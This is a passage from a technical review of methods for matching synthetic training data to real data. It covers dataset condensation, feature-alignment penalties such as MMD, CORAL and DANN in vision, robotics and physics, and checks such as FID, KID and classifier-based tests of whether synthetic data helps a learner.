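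The remedy is to match the real data less closely. At several layers of the network, a small classifier learns to tell the styles apart, and the features it relies on most are treated as style-sensitive. During matching, the method randomly blanks out about a third of the real features, favouring the style-sensitive ones, and leaves the synthetic features whole. Two penalties keep the synthetic images recognisable as their class when style-sensitive features are missing. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 39.7%. In an ablation with photographs as the unseen style, blanking out features during matching raised accuracy from 39.9% to 45.9%, and adding the penalties raised it to 48.4%.

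On harder data the gains were small in absolute terms. With 100 classes and six styles, the average rose from 6.2% to 8.5%, and even the full training data gave only 12.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from the discrepancy

The next table gives results on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class. The figure for CSDM comes from Wu and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues. IDM is the method from *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023).

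| Method | What it matches | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random real images | Nothing | 26.0 |
| Herding of real images | Means, by selection | 31.6 |
| Zhao and Bilen | Means | 48.9 |
| IDM | Means | 58.6 |
| M3D | Gaussian-kernel embeddings | 63.5 |
| DSDM | Means and covariances | 66.5 |
| CSDM | Characteristic functions, fixed frequencies | 71.2 |
| NCFM | Characteristic functions, learned frequencies | 71.8 |
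| All 50,000 real images | | 84.8 |

Experiments that isolate the discrepancy mostly do not support the idea that a richer discrepancy gives a better training set, although the table seems to show this trend from top to bottom. IDM still matched means, but gained almost ten points over Zhao and Bilen through factoring, a better choice of networks and a term that keeps the images recognisable as their class. M3D's kernel made little difference in its own ablation, and DSDM beat M3D without matching any moments beyond covariances.

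NCFM's reported accuracy depends partly on extra steps such as soft labels, in which a pretrained network gives each synthetic image a probability for every class. Without these steps it reached 68.9%, and without the learned frequencies as well it reached 65.6%. The learned frequencies account for 3.3 of the 22.9 points between Zhao and Bilen's method and NCFM. They helped more on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where they raised accuracy from 14.2% to 24.3%.

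Liu, Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They kept NCFM's training procedure and settings but replaced its characteristic functions and frequency network with plain mean matching. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this simpler version did about as well as NCFM and better than several well-known, more complex methods. This does not prove that matching means is sufficient on its own, because the procedure also includes a classification loss on the synthetic images, which they think indirectly aligns higher moments. But it suggests that most of NCFM's lead came from its networks, factoring and labels.

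The best evidence that the choice of discrepancy matters comes from the long-tailed data. NCFM and CSDM perform nearly equally well on balanced CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues found that NCFM's accuracy dropped much faster as the imbalance grew. Some of CSDM's advantage must come from its class weights, which set how much each kind of mismatch counts in each class. These weights would be useful with other discrepancies too.

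## Aligning the learner's features on real and synthetic data

If neither the generator nor the examples can change, we can still change how the learner represents them. The learner then trains on

task loss + λ × discrepancy(features of real inputs, features of synthetic inputs),

where the features are activations inside its own network and λ sets how much the match counts. The penalty has usually added less accuracy than a few labelled real examples do, and in several experiments it lowered accuracy.

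### One training step

1. Draw a batch of labelled synthetic examples and a batch of real ones.
2. Pass both through the same network and keep the activations at one or more chosen layers.
3. Compute the task loss on every example that has a label.
4. Estimate the discrepancy between the real and the synthetic activations.
5. Backpropagate the weighted sum and update the network.

Minimizing the discrepancy at a layer changes only that layer and the ones before it. Most methods use late layers, because early ones respond to edges and textures that look much the same in any dataset.

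Unlike a generator trained on MMD, the network moves the real points as well as the synthetic ones, so it can lower MMD² just by shrinking its features. For the wide simulator, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, multiplying every reading by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the bandwidth to 10, and MMD² falls from 0.094 to 0.0006. The match is no better than before, because the next layer can undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. Normalising the features before applying the kernel prevents this.

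The value of λ depends on the scale of the discrepancy, so it means little on its own. Published values run from 0.01 to 10,000. Many training schedules start with λ at 0 and raise it later, because aligning features is of little use before they describe the inputs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, for example, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched on their alignment penalty after 5,000 steps.

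The basic penalty needs only unlabelled real inputs. Labelled real examples can also be used in the task loss and to match features class by class. Some methods use pairs of real and synthetic images that show the same scene from the same camera position.

### From deep adaptation networks to DomainBed

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, brought the kernel test into deep networks. They had labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another, and started from AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two, and applied the penalty at each of the last three:

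(1/n) Σ J(h(y_i), c_i) + λ Σ MMD²_k(layer ℓ), for ℓ = 6, 7, 8,

where J is the classification loss on the n labelled examples. An earlier method had adapted a single layer, which Long and colleagues considered too few because several late layers transfer badly. Their kernel k is a weighted average of several kernels, with weights chosen to maximise the power of a two-sample test.

To save computation, they used the linear-time estimate of MMD, which is much noisier than the full estimate. The saving matters little in a deep network. With 64 examples from each source, the full estimate needs about 8,000 kernel values, which take less computation than passing one image through AlexNet.

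Layer 8 is the classifier's output, so the penalty also pushes the learner to predict each class as often on real data as on synthetic data, which forces errors if the class proportions differ. Long and colleagues argued that matching the output layer along with the others would also align the labels. But in the number-line example with flipped labels, the distributions of features and predictions both match perfectly, and every prediction on real data is wrong.

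Later methods kept the structure of the objective and replaced the discrepancy. CORAL, used as a training loss, compares covariance matrices and needs no bandwidth, but a small batch gives a poor estimate of a covariance matrix. For example, if the features are normal and vary in 20 independent directions with variance 1, two batches of 64 from the same distribution have an average CORAL value of 13. The true value is 0, and the squared Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix is only 20. The estimation error is smaller when the features vary less, so the penalty partly rewards reducing their variance.

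Adversarial alignment, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues used, replaces the formula with a discriminator. The best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it to the encoder.

#### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, and their papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test of nine methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. DomainBed holds out one source at a time for testing and trains on the others, so the matching methods had to match the training sources to one another. Four of the nine methods match features: MMD, CORAL (here matching means as well as covariances),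 DANN and a class-conditional version of DANN.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method 20 random hyperparameter settings and compared three rules for choosing among them. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training on the pooled data, with no matching term, performed as well as the best methods, so neither MMD nor CORAL had a clear advantage. On four datasets ordinary training also beat the best published results, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They used a larger network than most earlier work and strong image augmentation.

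The result applies only indirectly to synthetic data, because a learner in DomainBed gets no inputs from the test source, whereas feature alignment usually has some real inputs. It suggests that gains attributed to matching terms in earlier papers came from the network or the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Tuning λ on labelled real data uses those labels, so a fair baseline is a model trained directly on them.

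### How alignment removes useful features

The discrepancy is zero for a network that maps every input to the same vector. Only the task loss prevents this collapse, and it preserves a feature only to the extent that the feature helps on the labelled data.

A small example shows the trade-off. Two independent measurements, A and B, each have standard deviation 1 within a class. In the synthetic data, A averages 2 for positives and −2 for negatives, and B averages 1 and −1. The real data are the same except that A is 1 higher throughout. The best linear rule on the synthetic data predicts "positive" when 2A + B is above 0, and its error is 1.3% on synthetic data and 4.5% on real data. A linear encoder can remove the mismatch completely only by dropping A. That leaves the learner with B alone, and its error rises to 15.9% on both datasets, more than three times the real error without alignment.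 A few labelled real examples would reveal the offset, and correcting for it would bring the real error down to 1.3%.

Features can also disappear without any offset if the class proportions differ. With the earlier proportions of 90% positives in the synthetic data and 50% in the real data, A averages 1.6 in the synthetic data and 0 in the real data because it carries information about the class, so the penalty pushes the learner to drop it.

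#### Matching within classes

Class-conditional alignment, which computes the discrepancy separately for each class, removes the problem of unequal class proportions, but it does not fix the offset in A, which also appears within each class.

When the real examples have no labels, methods use the learner's own predictions on them as pseudo-labels. A wrong prediction then aligns a real example with the wrong class and makes the mistake harder to undo. Batches can also contain too few images per class. A batch of 64 images from 100 classes has fewer than one per class on average, but the unbiased estimate of MMD needs at least two, so the sampler has to pick a few classes and draw many images from each.

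Optimal transport offers a softer form of class-conditional alignment. *DeepJDOT*, a 2018 method, pairs labelled with unlabelled examples by minimizing the sum of the distances between their features and between their labels, using predictions in place of missing labels. The prediction penalty of Nguyen and colleagues is related, since it compares outputs only among similar images. But conditioning on class does not guarantee better results. In DomainBed, the class-conditional version of DANN had no clear advantage over ordinary training.

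### Generated images in small training sets

*Cap2Aug* (Roy, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used feature alignment when only 2 to 16 real images per class were available. A captioning model described each real image, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 then edited the image using the caption of another image from the same class. For example, editing an image of a guitar with the caption of a man playing one produced a picture of a guitarist. A small trainable network on top of frozen CLIP features then learned from both the real and synthetic images, with a penalty on the MMD between its outputs for the two kinds.

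Their ablation covers satellite images (EuroSAT), scenes (SUN397) and human actions (UCF101), with 2, 4, 8 and 16 real images per class. Averaged over the twelve cases, adding the synthetic images raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding the MMD penalty raised it by a further 0.25. The largest gain from MMD was 1.4 points, on EuroSAT with four real images per class. With 8 or 16 real images per class, the gain from MMD averaged 0.05 points.

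Even these gains are probably overstated. A separate table gives the accuracies for λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and in eleven of the twelve cases the figure credited to MMD is the best of the four. For EuroSAT with 16 images per class, the best λ was 0, meaning no MMD penalty. Taking the best of four runs would produce a small gain even if the penalty did nothing. The runs were also noisy. With four EuroSAT images per class, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, although such a small weight should have little effect.

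In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber compared adversarial alignment with mixing real and generated images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on real images for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Real data | Generator | Mixing | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 images per class | LSGM | 85.7 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 images per class | StyleGAN-XL | 79.4 | 81.0 |
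| Birds | Projected GAN | 52.9 | 57.3 |
| Birds | StyleGAN-XL | 52.3 | 55.8 |
| Flowers | Projected GAN | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| Flowers | StyleGAN-XL | 60.6 | 58.8 |
| Industrial products A | DT-GAN | 86.7 | 77.1 |
| Industrial products B | DT-GAN | 90.8 | 87.6 |
| Industrial products C | DT-GAN | 86.9 | 77.1 |

Alignment helped on the bird data but seriously hurt performance on the industrial data. Wang, Schmedding and Huber suggest that such methods suit large shifts, such as from cartoons to photographs, and miss the finer differences between generated and real images. A simpler explanation may be that DANN matches features without regard to class, while the real and synthetic industrial data had different class proportions. The researchers had generated the synthetic images to balance classes that were unbalanced in the real data.

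They propose two remedies. Pretrained Guidance keeps the distances between the learner's features for different images close to those in a frozen pretrained network. Real Guidance compares gradients instead. If the gradient from the synthetic batch points against the gradient from the real batch, they subtract the conflicting component, so the synthetic gradient no longer directly counteracts the real one. Real Guidance on its own beat mixing in all nine cases, by 1 to 6 points. They tuned the weights for their own methods on each dataset but used default settings for DANN, which probably widened the gap between their methods and DANN.

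### Fifty paired photographs

*Active Sim-to-Real Gap Reduction for Industrial Inspection* (Zhuge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a much larger benefit. The researchers trained a detector to find a pressure gauge on a wall, using 550 rendered images of a simulated room. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or places boxes badly. The detector scored 0.98 on rendered images but only 0.25 on photographs of the real room, where the gauge looked slightly different. With 50 real photographs and an alignment penalty, it scored 0.89.

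They used a determinantal point process, a sampling method that favours varied sets, to choose which photographs to take. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of its matrix of pairwise similarities. For two images with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so near-duplicates are almost never chosen together. They then photographed the real room from the 50 chosen camera positions, giving 50 pairs.

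The detector represents each image by 300 vectors with 256 numbers each. For each image, Zhuge and colleagues took the mean and variance of each number over the 300 vectors, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the resulting normal distributions for the two images in a pair:

½ Σ [ log(σ_s²/σ_r²) − 1 + σ_r²/σ_s² + (μ_r − μ_s)²/σ_s² ],

where the sum runs over the 256 numbers, r stands for the real image and s for the synthetic one. The penalty therefore compares individual pairs and not the two datasets as wholes. A weight of λ = 5 worked better than 1, which aligned too little, or 10, which made the features less useful for detection.

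Their ablation separates the photographs from the alignment. The test set contains 47 images with a gauge and three without.

| Training | mAP | Gauges found |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 0.252 | 13 |
| Plus 50 randomly chosen photographs | 0.706 | 33 |
| The same, with KL alignment | 0.795 | 38 |
| Plus 50 photographs chosen for variety | 0.742 | 36 |
| The same, aligning only the means | 0.732 | 35 |
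| The same, with KL alignment | 0.885 | 42 |

Adding the real photographs accounts for 0.49 of the 0.63 improvement, and the alignment for 0.14. With random photographs, the alignment added 0.09. With 25 pairs, the aligned detector scored 0.753, about the same as the unaligned detector with 50 photographs, so in this task the alignment penalty helped about as much as doubling the real data.

Over ten further runs, the full method averaged 0.891 with a standard deviation of 0.041. Zhuge and colleagues report no repeats for the other rows, and the difference between 36 and 42 gauges is only six images. The study also covers only one object in one room. Aligning only the means added nothing, but the weight on that penalty may have been wrong, since Zhuge and colleagues kept the same settings throughout and the two penalties have different scales. Pushing the unpaired synthetic images away from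 the paired ones lowered the score to 0.693, below training without any alignment.

### Simulation and data in particle physics

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to recorded ones, so they need a classifier that behaves the same on both. For example, a classifier might accept 10% of background events in both simulated and real data, but 50% of simulated signal events and 52% of real ones. The measured rate of signal events would then be 5% too high, because the relative error is 0.02 / (0.50 − 0.10). A slightly less accurate classifier that accepted the same share of simulated and real signal events could give a better measurement.

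Karlberg, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation in Colliders*, added λ × MMD to the loss of a small network that separates two ways of producing a Higgs boson. The labelled events came from Pythia, a program that simulates how the particles from a collision turn into the sprays a detector records. Another simulator, Herwig, supplied the signal events in the unlabelled "data", so the true labels were known for checking. They did ten runs at each of five values of λ, from 10 to 10,000, and conclude that MMD reduces the difference between the two simulators and so the uncertainty of the measurement. Because both datasets were simulated, the test doesn't show how well the method works on real collisions.

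Karlberg and colleagues also had to choose a model without real labels. In practice a physicist can see only the accuracy on simulation and the MMD between simulation and data, and neither measures accuracy on the data. In their main test they picked the training epoch with the best accuracy on simulation. When both signal and background differed, they picked the one with the lowest MMD.

### Robot policies

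Robotics has the clearest tests of feature alignment, because simulated demonstrations are plentiful and real ones take a person's time. In co-training, a policy learns from both by imitating the demonstrated action for each observation. The data has no classes, so the counterpart of class-conditional alignment is matching the features of observations that call for similar movements.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, align features from simulated and real observations with optimal transport. The transport cost between a simulated observation and a real one is the distance between their visual features plus the distance between the robot's joint or gripper positions. They first wanted to compare actions instead of positions, but the same movement can correspond to different commands in simulation and on a real robot.

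Ordinary transport has to match every point, and 1,000 simulated demonstrations cover many situations that 10 to 25 real ones do not. Their unbalanced version therefore pays a penalty for leaving points unmatched instead of forbidding it:

min over plans Π: ⟨Π, C⟩ + ε Σ Π log Π + τ KL(Π1 ‖ p) + τ KL(Πᵀ1 ‖ q),

where C is the table of costs, and p and q are the uniform weights of the simulated and real points in the batch. The encoder then trains to lower the cost of the best plan, with λ = 0.1. Random batches would rarely contain matching moments of a task, so the sampler favours pairs of demonstrations with similar movements.

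For a controlled comparison, Cheng and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that differed in viewpoint, texture or sensor noise. The table gives average success rates in per cent. "Seen" means starting positions that the few target demonstrations covered.

| Method | Images, seen | Images, unseen | Point clouds, seen | Point clouds, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target demonstrations only | 48 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
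| MMD | 50 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| Plain co-training | 71 | 28 | 62 | 47 |
| Unbalanced transport | 78 | 36 | 68 | 59 |

Matching the overall feature distributions with MMD did worse than plain co-training in three of the four columns. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to coarse alignment disrupting the structure the policy needs. On a real robot, their method raised success over plain co-training from 53% to 73% with images and from 67% to 77% with point clouds. In situations that only the simulated demonstrations covered, success rose from 10% to 40% with images and from 50% to 67% with point clouds. They did not test MMD on the real robot. The sampler seems to be essential, since the method generalised poorly without it.

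#### When overlap hurts

Lei and colleagues explain why more alignment is not always better. Let w be the weight of the real data in the loss. The ideal co-trained policy averages what it would have learned from each dataset, and the weight on the real one is

w p / (w p + (1 − w) q),

where p and q measure how densely real and simulated examples lie around the current observation and action. Take w = 0.1. If the two sets of features overlap completely and the actions are equally likely under both, the real data get a weight of 0.1, and the policy mostly copies the simulator, even where the simulator's physics is wrong. If simulated examples are fifty times sparser there, the weight rises to 0.85, and simulation fills in gaps without dominating. If the features don't overlap at all, it is 1, and the simulated data teach the policy nothing.

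The experiments fit this account. Policies were trained on 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones for three tasks, including hanging up a mug. Plain co-training alone brought the two sets of features close together when w was between about 0.016 and 0.3, and in most settings closer features went with higher success. But the correlation could turn negative when the target simulator looked the same but had different masses, friction and object sizes, because identical-looking observations then required different actions. Even when the features looked aligned, a small classifier could still tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, so the policies had kept the information they needed to adapt.

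They then compared alignment penalties on a real robot, with 30 trials per task at each of three values of w. One of their methods, domain labelling, gives the policy an extra input identifying each example's source. Another method combines this label with an adversarial penalty on the remaining features. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with the best w for each task and then averaged over all three values.

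| Method | Best w | All three w |
|---|---|---|
| Plain co-training | 51 | 39 |
| Optimal transport penalty | 48 | 39 |
| Adversarial penalty | 48 | 38 |
| Domain label | 51 | 40 |
| Domain label and adversarial penalty | 62 | 52 |
| The same, blending the labelled and unlabelled predictions equally | 70 | 54 |

Neither penalty helped on its own. The transport penalty left out the sampler that pairs similar demonstrations, which may be why it did not reproduce the gains of Cheng and colleagues. Combining the label with the penalty raised success by about 13 points, averaged over all values of w. The label lets the policy act differently on real and synthetic data, while the aligned features carry over what the two share. But it requires real demonstrations with recorded actions, which many users of unlabelled alignment do not have.

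## Checking that the matching worked

A low training loss is weak evidence that the matching worked, because training may have lowered it without making the synthetic data more useful. Four checks give better evidence. The first two compare the datasets directly and need little compute, the third involves training the learner, and the fourth tests for failures that don't show up in an average.

### New real data and a new encoder

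The first check is to recompute the discrepancy with real data and an encoder that were not used in training. This requires setting some real data aside before training and splitting them into two halves. The discrepancy between the halves is the floor, which is what a perfect generator would score on average. The check compares this floor with the discrepancy between one half and a synthetic sample as large as the other half. Repeating the random split several times shows how much the floor varies, and for MMD a permutation test estimates this variation more formally.

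The floor can be well above zero. *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026) reports an FID of 10.98 between two samples of 3,000 real images. A generator that scores 13 with 3,000 images is therefore close to the floor, but the same score with 50,000 images would probably mean a clear mismatch. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used a floor of 14.71, the FID between two independent sets of real embryo images, with about 1,000 images per calculation. Independent datasets may differ for reasons other than chance, which would make such a floor too lenient.

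The new encoder matters because a generator can overfit the one it trained against. Feng and colleagues use a scale on which real validation images score 1. A released drifting model scored 0.97 on one of the 14 encoders, about the same as real images, but 18.2 on another and 5.93 on average.

Comparing the synthetic data with the generator's training data also helps. If the synthetic data are clearly closer to the training data than to the held-out real data, the generator has overfitted to its training examples or copied them.

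### FID, KID and CMMD

Published checks of this kind mostly use one of three scores.

| Score | Encoder | Discrepancy | Effect of a small sample | Differences it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | InceptionV3 | Squared Fréchet distance | Too high | All beyond means and covariances |
| KID (kernel inception distance) | InceptionV3 | Unbiased MMD² with a cubic polynomial kernel | Right on average, but noisy | All beyond the first three moments |
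| CMMD | CLIP | MMD² with a Gaussian kernel | Right on average if the estimate leaves out self-pairs | Those much finer or broader than the bandwidth |

All three also miss any differences that their encoder discards. The standard KID kernel is (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features, although *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as rational quadratic.

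FID is biased upward because chance differences between the sample means and covariances add to the distance, even when both samples come from the same distribution. If the d features are independent and normal with variance 1, and each sample has n points, the means add about 2d/n to the squared Fréchet distance and the covariances add about d(d + 1)/(2n). With 20 features and 1,000 points per sample, the total is 0.25, as much as a true shift of half a standard deviation in the mean of one feature. With 10,000 points it is 0.025. The covariance part grows with the square of d, and InceptionV3 has 2,048 features, so FIDs from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

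KID avoids the bias, but its estimates are still noisy. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, judged it too variable to use on individual ImageNet classes, even with about 1,000 training images in each.

Biased MMD estimates behave like FID. The table gives more results from the graph-generation experiment of Krimmel, Wiens and colleagues, which varied only the number of generated graphs. It shows the mean and standard deviation of the MMD² estimates, both multiplied by 1,000, for three ways of describing a graph.

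| Generated graphs | Edges per node | Clustering | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.86 ± 0.56 | 42.1 ± 14.4 | 4.73 ± 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.56 ± 0.29 | 26.8 ± 7.6 | 2.59 ± 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 21.7 ± 4.3 | 1.61 ± 0.32 |
| 1,024 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 17.2 ± 1.7 | 1.18 ± 0.20 |

With 32 graphs, the estimates are two to four times as high as with 1,024. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) recommends unbiased estimates, larger samples and reporting the variance across subsamples. With the usual 20 to 40 graphs, even unbiased estimates varied too much to rank generators.

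The choice of encoder causes other errors. InceptionV3 was trained on ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites work in which FID rated diffusion models' pictures of faces worse than people did. It also cites evidence that FID depends on how closely the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated images matches the mix in the real images, which can make FID misleading for data such as faces.

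The standard versions of the three scores don't use labels. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 after deliberately making some of the labels wrong. Even when half of the labels were wrong, FID stayed fairly stable, but the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigned to the intended class fell from 94% to 41%. Anyone with a classifier trained on real data can run the same test on a synthetic training set in minutes.

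### A classifier that tells real from synthetic

The second check is to train a classifier to tell real examples from synthetic ones and test it on examples it has not seen. Bischoff and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each example was used for testing once. The first check measures a fixed set of differences, whereas the classifier searches for them.

Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues turn the classifier's probabilities into a score. If D(x) is the probability it gives to x being real, the score before taking a square root is

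1 + ½ E_P log₂ D(x) + ½ E_Q log₂(1 − D(y)).

A classifier that always answers ½ scores 0, and one that is always certain and right scores 1. Apart from sampling error, any classifier's score is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q. A high score therefore shows that P and Q differ, but a low score may only mean that the classifier is weak. The method fits one classifier for each way of describing a graph, chooses the best description by cross-validation on half of the data, and computes the final score on the other half.

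One test of the classifier score used graphs whose validity a program can check. As a diffusion model took more denoising steps, the share of valid planar graphs rose, and the classifier score tracked that share with an absolute correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for five MMD scores. The classifier score also detected differences that validity checks miss, since graphs can be valid individually and still have the wrong distribution. One generator had the highest share of valid, unique and new planar graphs, at 94%, yet the classifier distinguished its graphs from real ones more easily than it did the graphs of a generator with 86%. The experiments did not include training a model on the generated graphs.

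High accuracy in this check does not settle whether synthetic data is useful for training. Odunlami and colleagues could separate real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, but architectures that did better on the generated images also tended to do better on the real ones. The classifier may also be using a trivial difference. In the plankton study, the average aspect ratio was 1.19 for generated images and 1.40 for real ones, which could be enough to identify many of the generated images. The synthetic examples that the classifier recognises with most confidence are worth looking at, because they often show what is wrong.

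### The learner with and without the matching term

The third check is to train the learner on synthetic data made with the matching term and on data made without it, keeping everything else the same, and compare the errors on real data. It is the only check that measures what the user wants, which is low error on real data. The test has to use real data because a learner with low error on synthetic images can still have very high error on real ones.

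A fair comparison keeps the number of examples, the augmentation and the tuning effort the same. Training on the real data alone and on the real data with some examples duplicated also provides useful baselines. The plankton study compares its generated images with such duplicates when it tops up rare classes to 100 images. Without the duplicated-data baseline, a gain from balancing the classes looks like a gain from synthetic data.

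The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gain. In the ImageNette experiment of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, the matching term added 0.4 points and repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3. With three seeds for each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(2/3) = 0.24, so a gain of 0.4 is 1.6 standard deviations. With eight seeds, the same gain is 2.7 standard deviations. More seeds do not help if the real test set is too small.

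Each seed should ideally retrain the generator as well as the learner. When Krimmel, Wiens and colleagues trained the same graph generator three times, the median share of valid planar graphs was 79.2%, and one run differed from the median by 7.1 points. Each share was measured on 1,024 graphs, and sampling that many gives a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so most of the variation came from training.

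### Whether the scores predict accuracy

The third check would be unnecessary if FID or KID predicted the learner's accuracy. Ravuri and Vinyals tested this in 2019. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated one of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and measured its accuracy on real validation images, which they called the classification accuracy score. By their count, others had already come up with the idea independently at least four times. At the time, the test took ten hours and about $15 of cloud computing per generator.

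| Training images | Resolution | Accuracy on real images (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 | 68.8 | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 128 | 40.6 | 4.22 |
| HAM (an autoregressive model) | 128 | 54.1 | 46.05 |
| Real | 256 | 73.1 | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 42.7 | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 (also autoregressive) | 256 | 54.8 | 38.05 |
| Real, compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 69.9 | 8.69 |

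BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than the other generators, but classifiers trained on its images were 12 to 13 points less accurate. The restored images in the last row look nearly identical to the originals and train almost as good a classifier, yet their FID is more than three times as high.

Within a single generator, BigGAN-deep, FID tracked accuracy better than the summary figure suggests. Ravuri and Vinyals report a correlation of only 0.16 between the two across values of truncation, a setting that trades variety for image quality. But as truncation rose from 0.2 to 1.0, FID improved steadily from 20.75 to 7.42 and accuracy rose from 5.1% to 39.1%. At higher truncation, FID got worse while accuracy peaked at 42.7%, so choosing the setting with the best FID would have given accuracy 3.6 points below the peak.

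They also found that the best images for replacing real data were not the best for adding to it. Low-variety BigGAN-deep images did badly as replacements but raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the five best guesses) by about 0.2 points when added to the real set. The other synthetic images lowered it. So the test has to use the synthetic data in the same way as the final system will.

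#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Wu, Liu and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison, using 24 versions of three retinal image generators. In one task, only 2,616 of about 81,000 training photographs showed glaucoma, so they added 75,921 generated glaucoma images to balance the classes. They ranked the versions by each of seven scores, including FID, KID and CMMD, and by how well classifiers trained on the mix of real and generated images performed.

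For the GAN, worse scores tended to go with better classifiers. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.64 to 0.69, where 1 means that the version with the worse score always gave the better classifier. For FID, the version with the worse score gave the better classifier in about 38 of the 45 pairs of versions. Bad labels don't seem to explain this, since a classifier trained on real photographs recognised glaucoma in 93.2% of the generated ones. However, the ten versions were successive stages of one training run, so the result is closer to one observation than to 45.

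For the two diffusion models, every correlation had the right sign, but none was significant. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.43 in size. With only seven versions of each model, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so these results are inconclusive.

The seven scores mostly agreed with one another, even though they used four different encoders, one of them pretrained on retinal images. FID, KID and CMMD therefore don't provide three separate pieces of evidence when they all improve together.

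Other studies give mixed results. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) compared two versions of a generator of medical scans, only one of which was pretrained on natural images. The pretrained version had the lower FID (40.81 against 72.67) and gave the better classifier, with a macro F1 of 0.47 against 0.43. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and macro F1 averages it over classes.) Real data gave 0.72, so pretraining closed only about a seventh of the gap to real data despite the large improvement in FID. In skin imaging, *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a comparison of a GAN with a diffusion model in which better FID and KID did not reliably mean a better classifier. Changes in preprocessing that hardly affected FID and KID did affect the gains in classifier performance.

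Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, found that how well the Fréchet distance predicts the learner's F1 depends on the encoder. The correlation should be strongly negative, since a smaller distance is meant to indicate a better match. Across five datasets, it was −0.96 on ResNet-18 features, but 0.11 on DINOv2 features and 0.52 on CLIP features. The accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features, tested on real examples, had a correlation of 0.99 or more with F1 for all three encoders.

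The evidence for that last result is limited, because each correlation is computed from only five points, one per dataset. Both the linear classifier and the learner will also be accurate on an easy task, whatever the synthetic data are like, so the correlation may partly reflect how easy each task is. Desai and Narendra make a similar objection and propose their own measure, which needs no extra real test data. They take the difference between each synthetic image's features and those of the real image it came from, then compute how much of a classifier's weight vector these differences can reproduce, where the classifier was trained on real data. The measure's correlation with F1 was 0.77 to 0.99 on the same five datasets.

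On this evidence, the scores can be used to detect a generator that is far off, but they are not reliable for choosing among reasonable ones.

### Classes, rare cases and copies

The fourth check breaks down the learner's results on real data by class. In Ravuri and Vinyals's experiment, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images scored 0% on four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), although on six others it did slightly better than the classifier trained on real images. Failures in classes this small barely change a discrepancy computed over the whole dataset.

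Overall accuracy can hide them too. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' test set, 654 of the 20,289 photographs show glaucoma, so a classifier that never predicted glaucoma would be 96.8% accurate. They therefore used the F1 score for the glaucoma class.

Accuracy measured on small groups is noisy. With 50 test images in a class and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so among 1,000 classes some will show a sharp drop by chance. One remedy is to use half of the test data to find suspicious classes and the other half to check them. For a rare subgroup with 30 real cases, even a perfect result doesn't rule out a true error rate of 10%, since a learner with that error rate gets all 30 right about 4% of the time.

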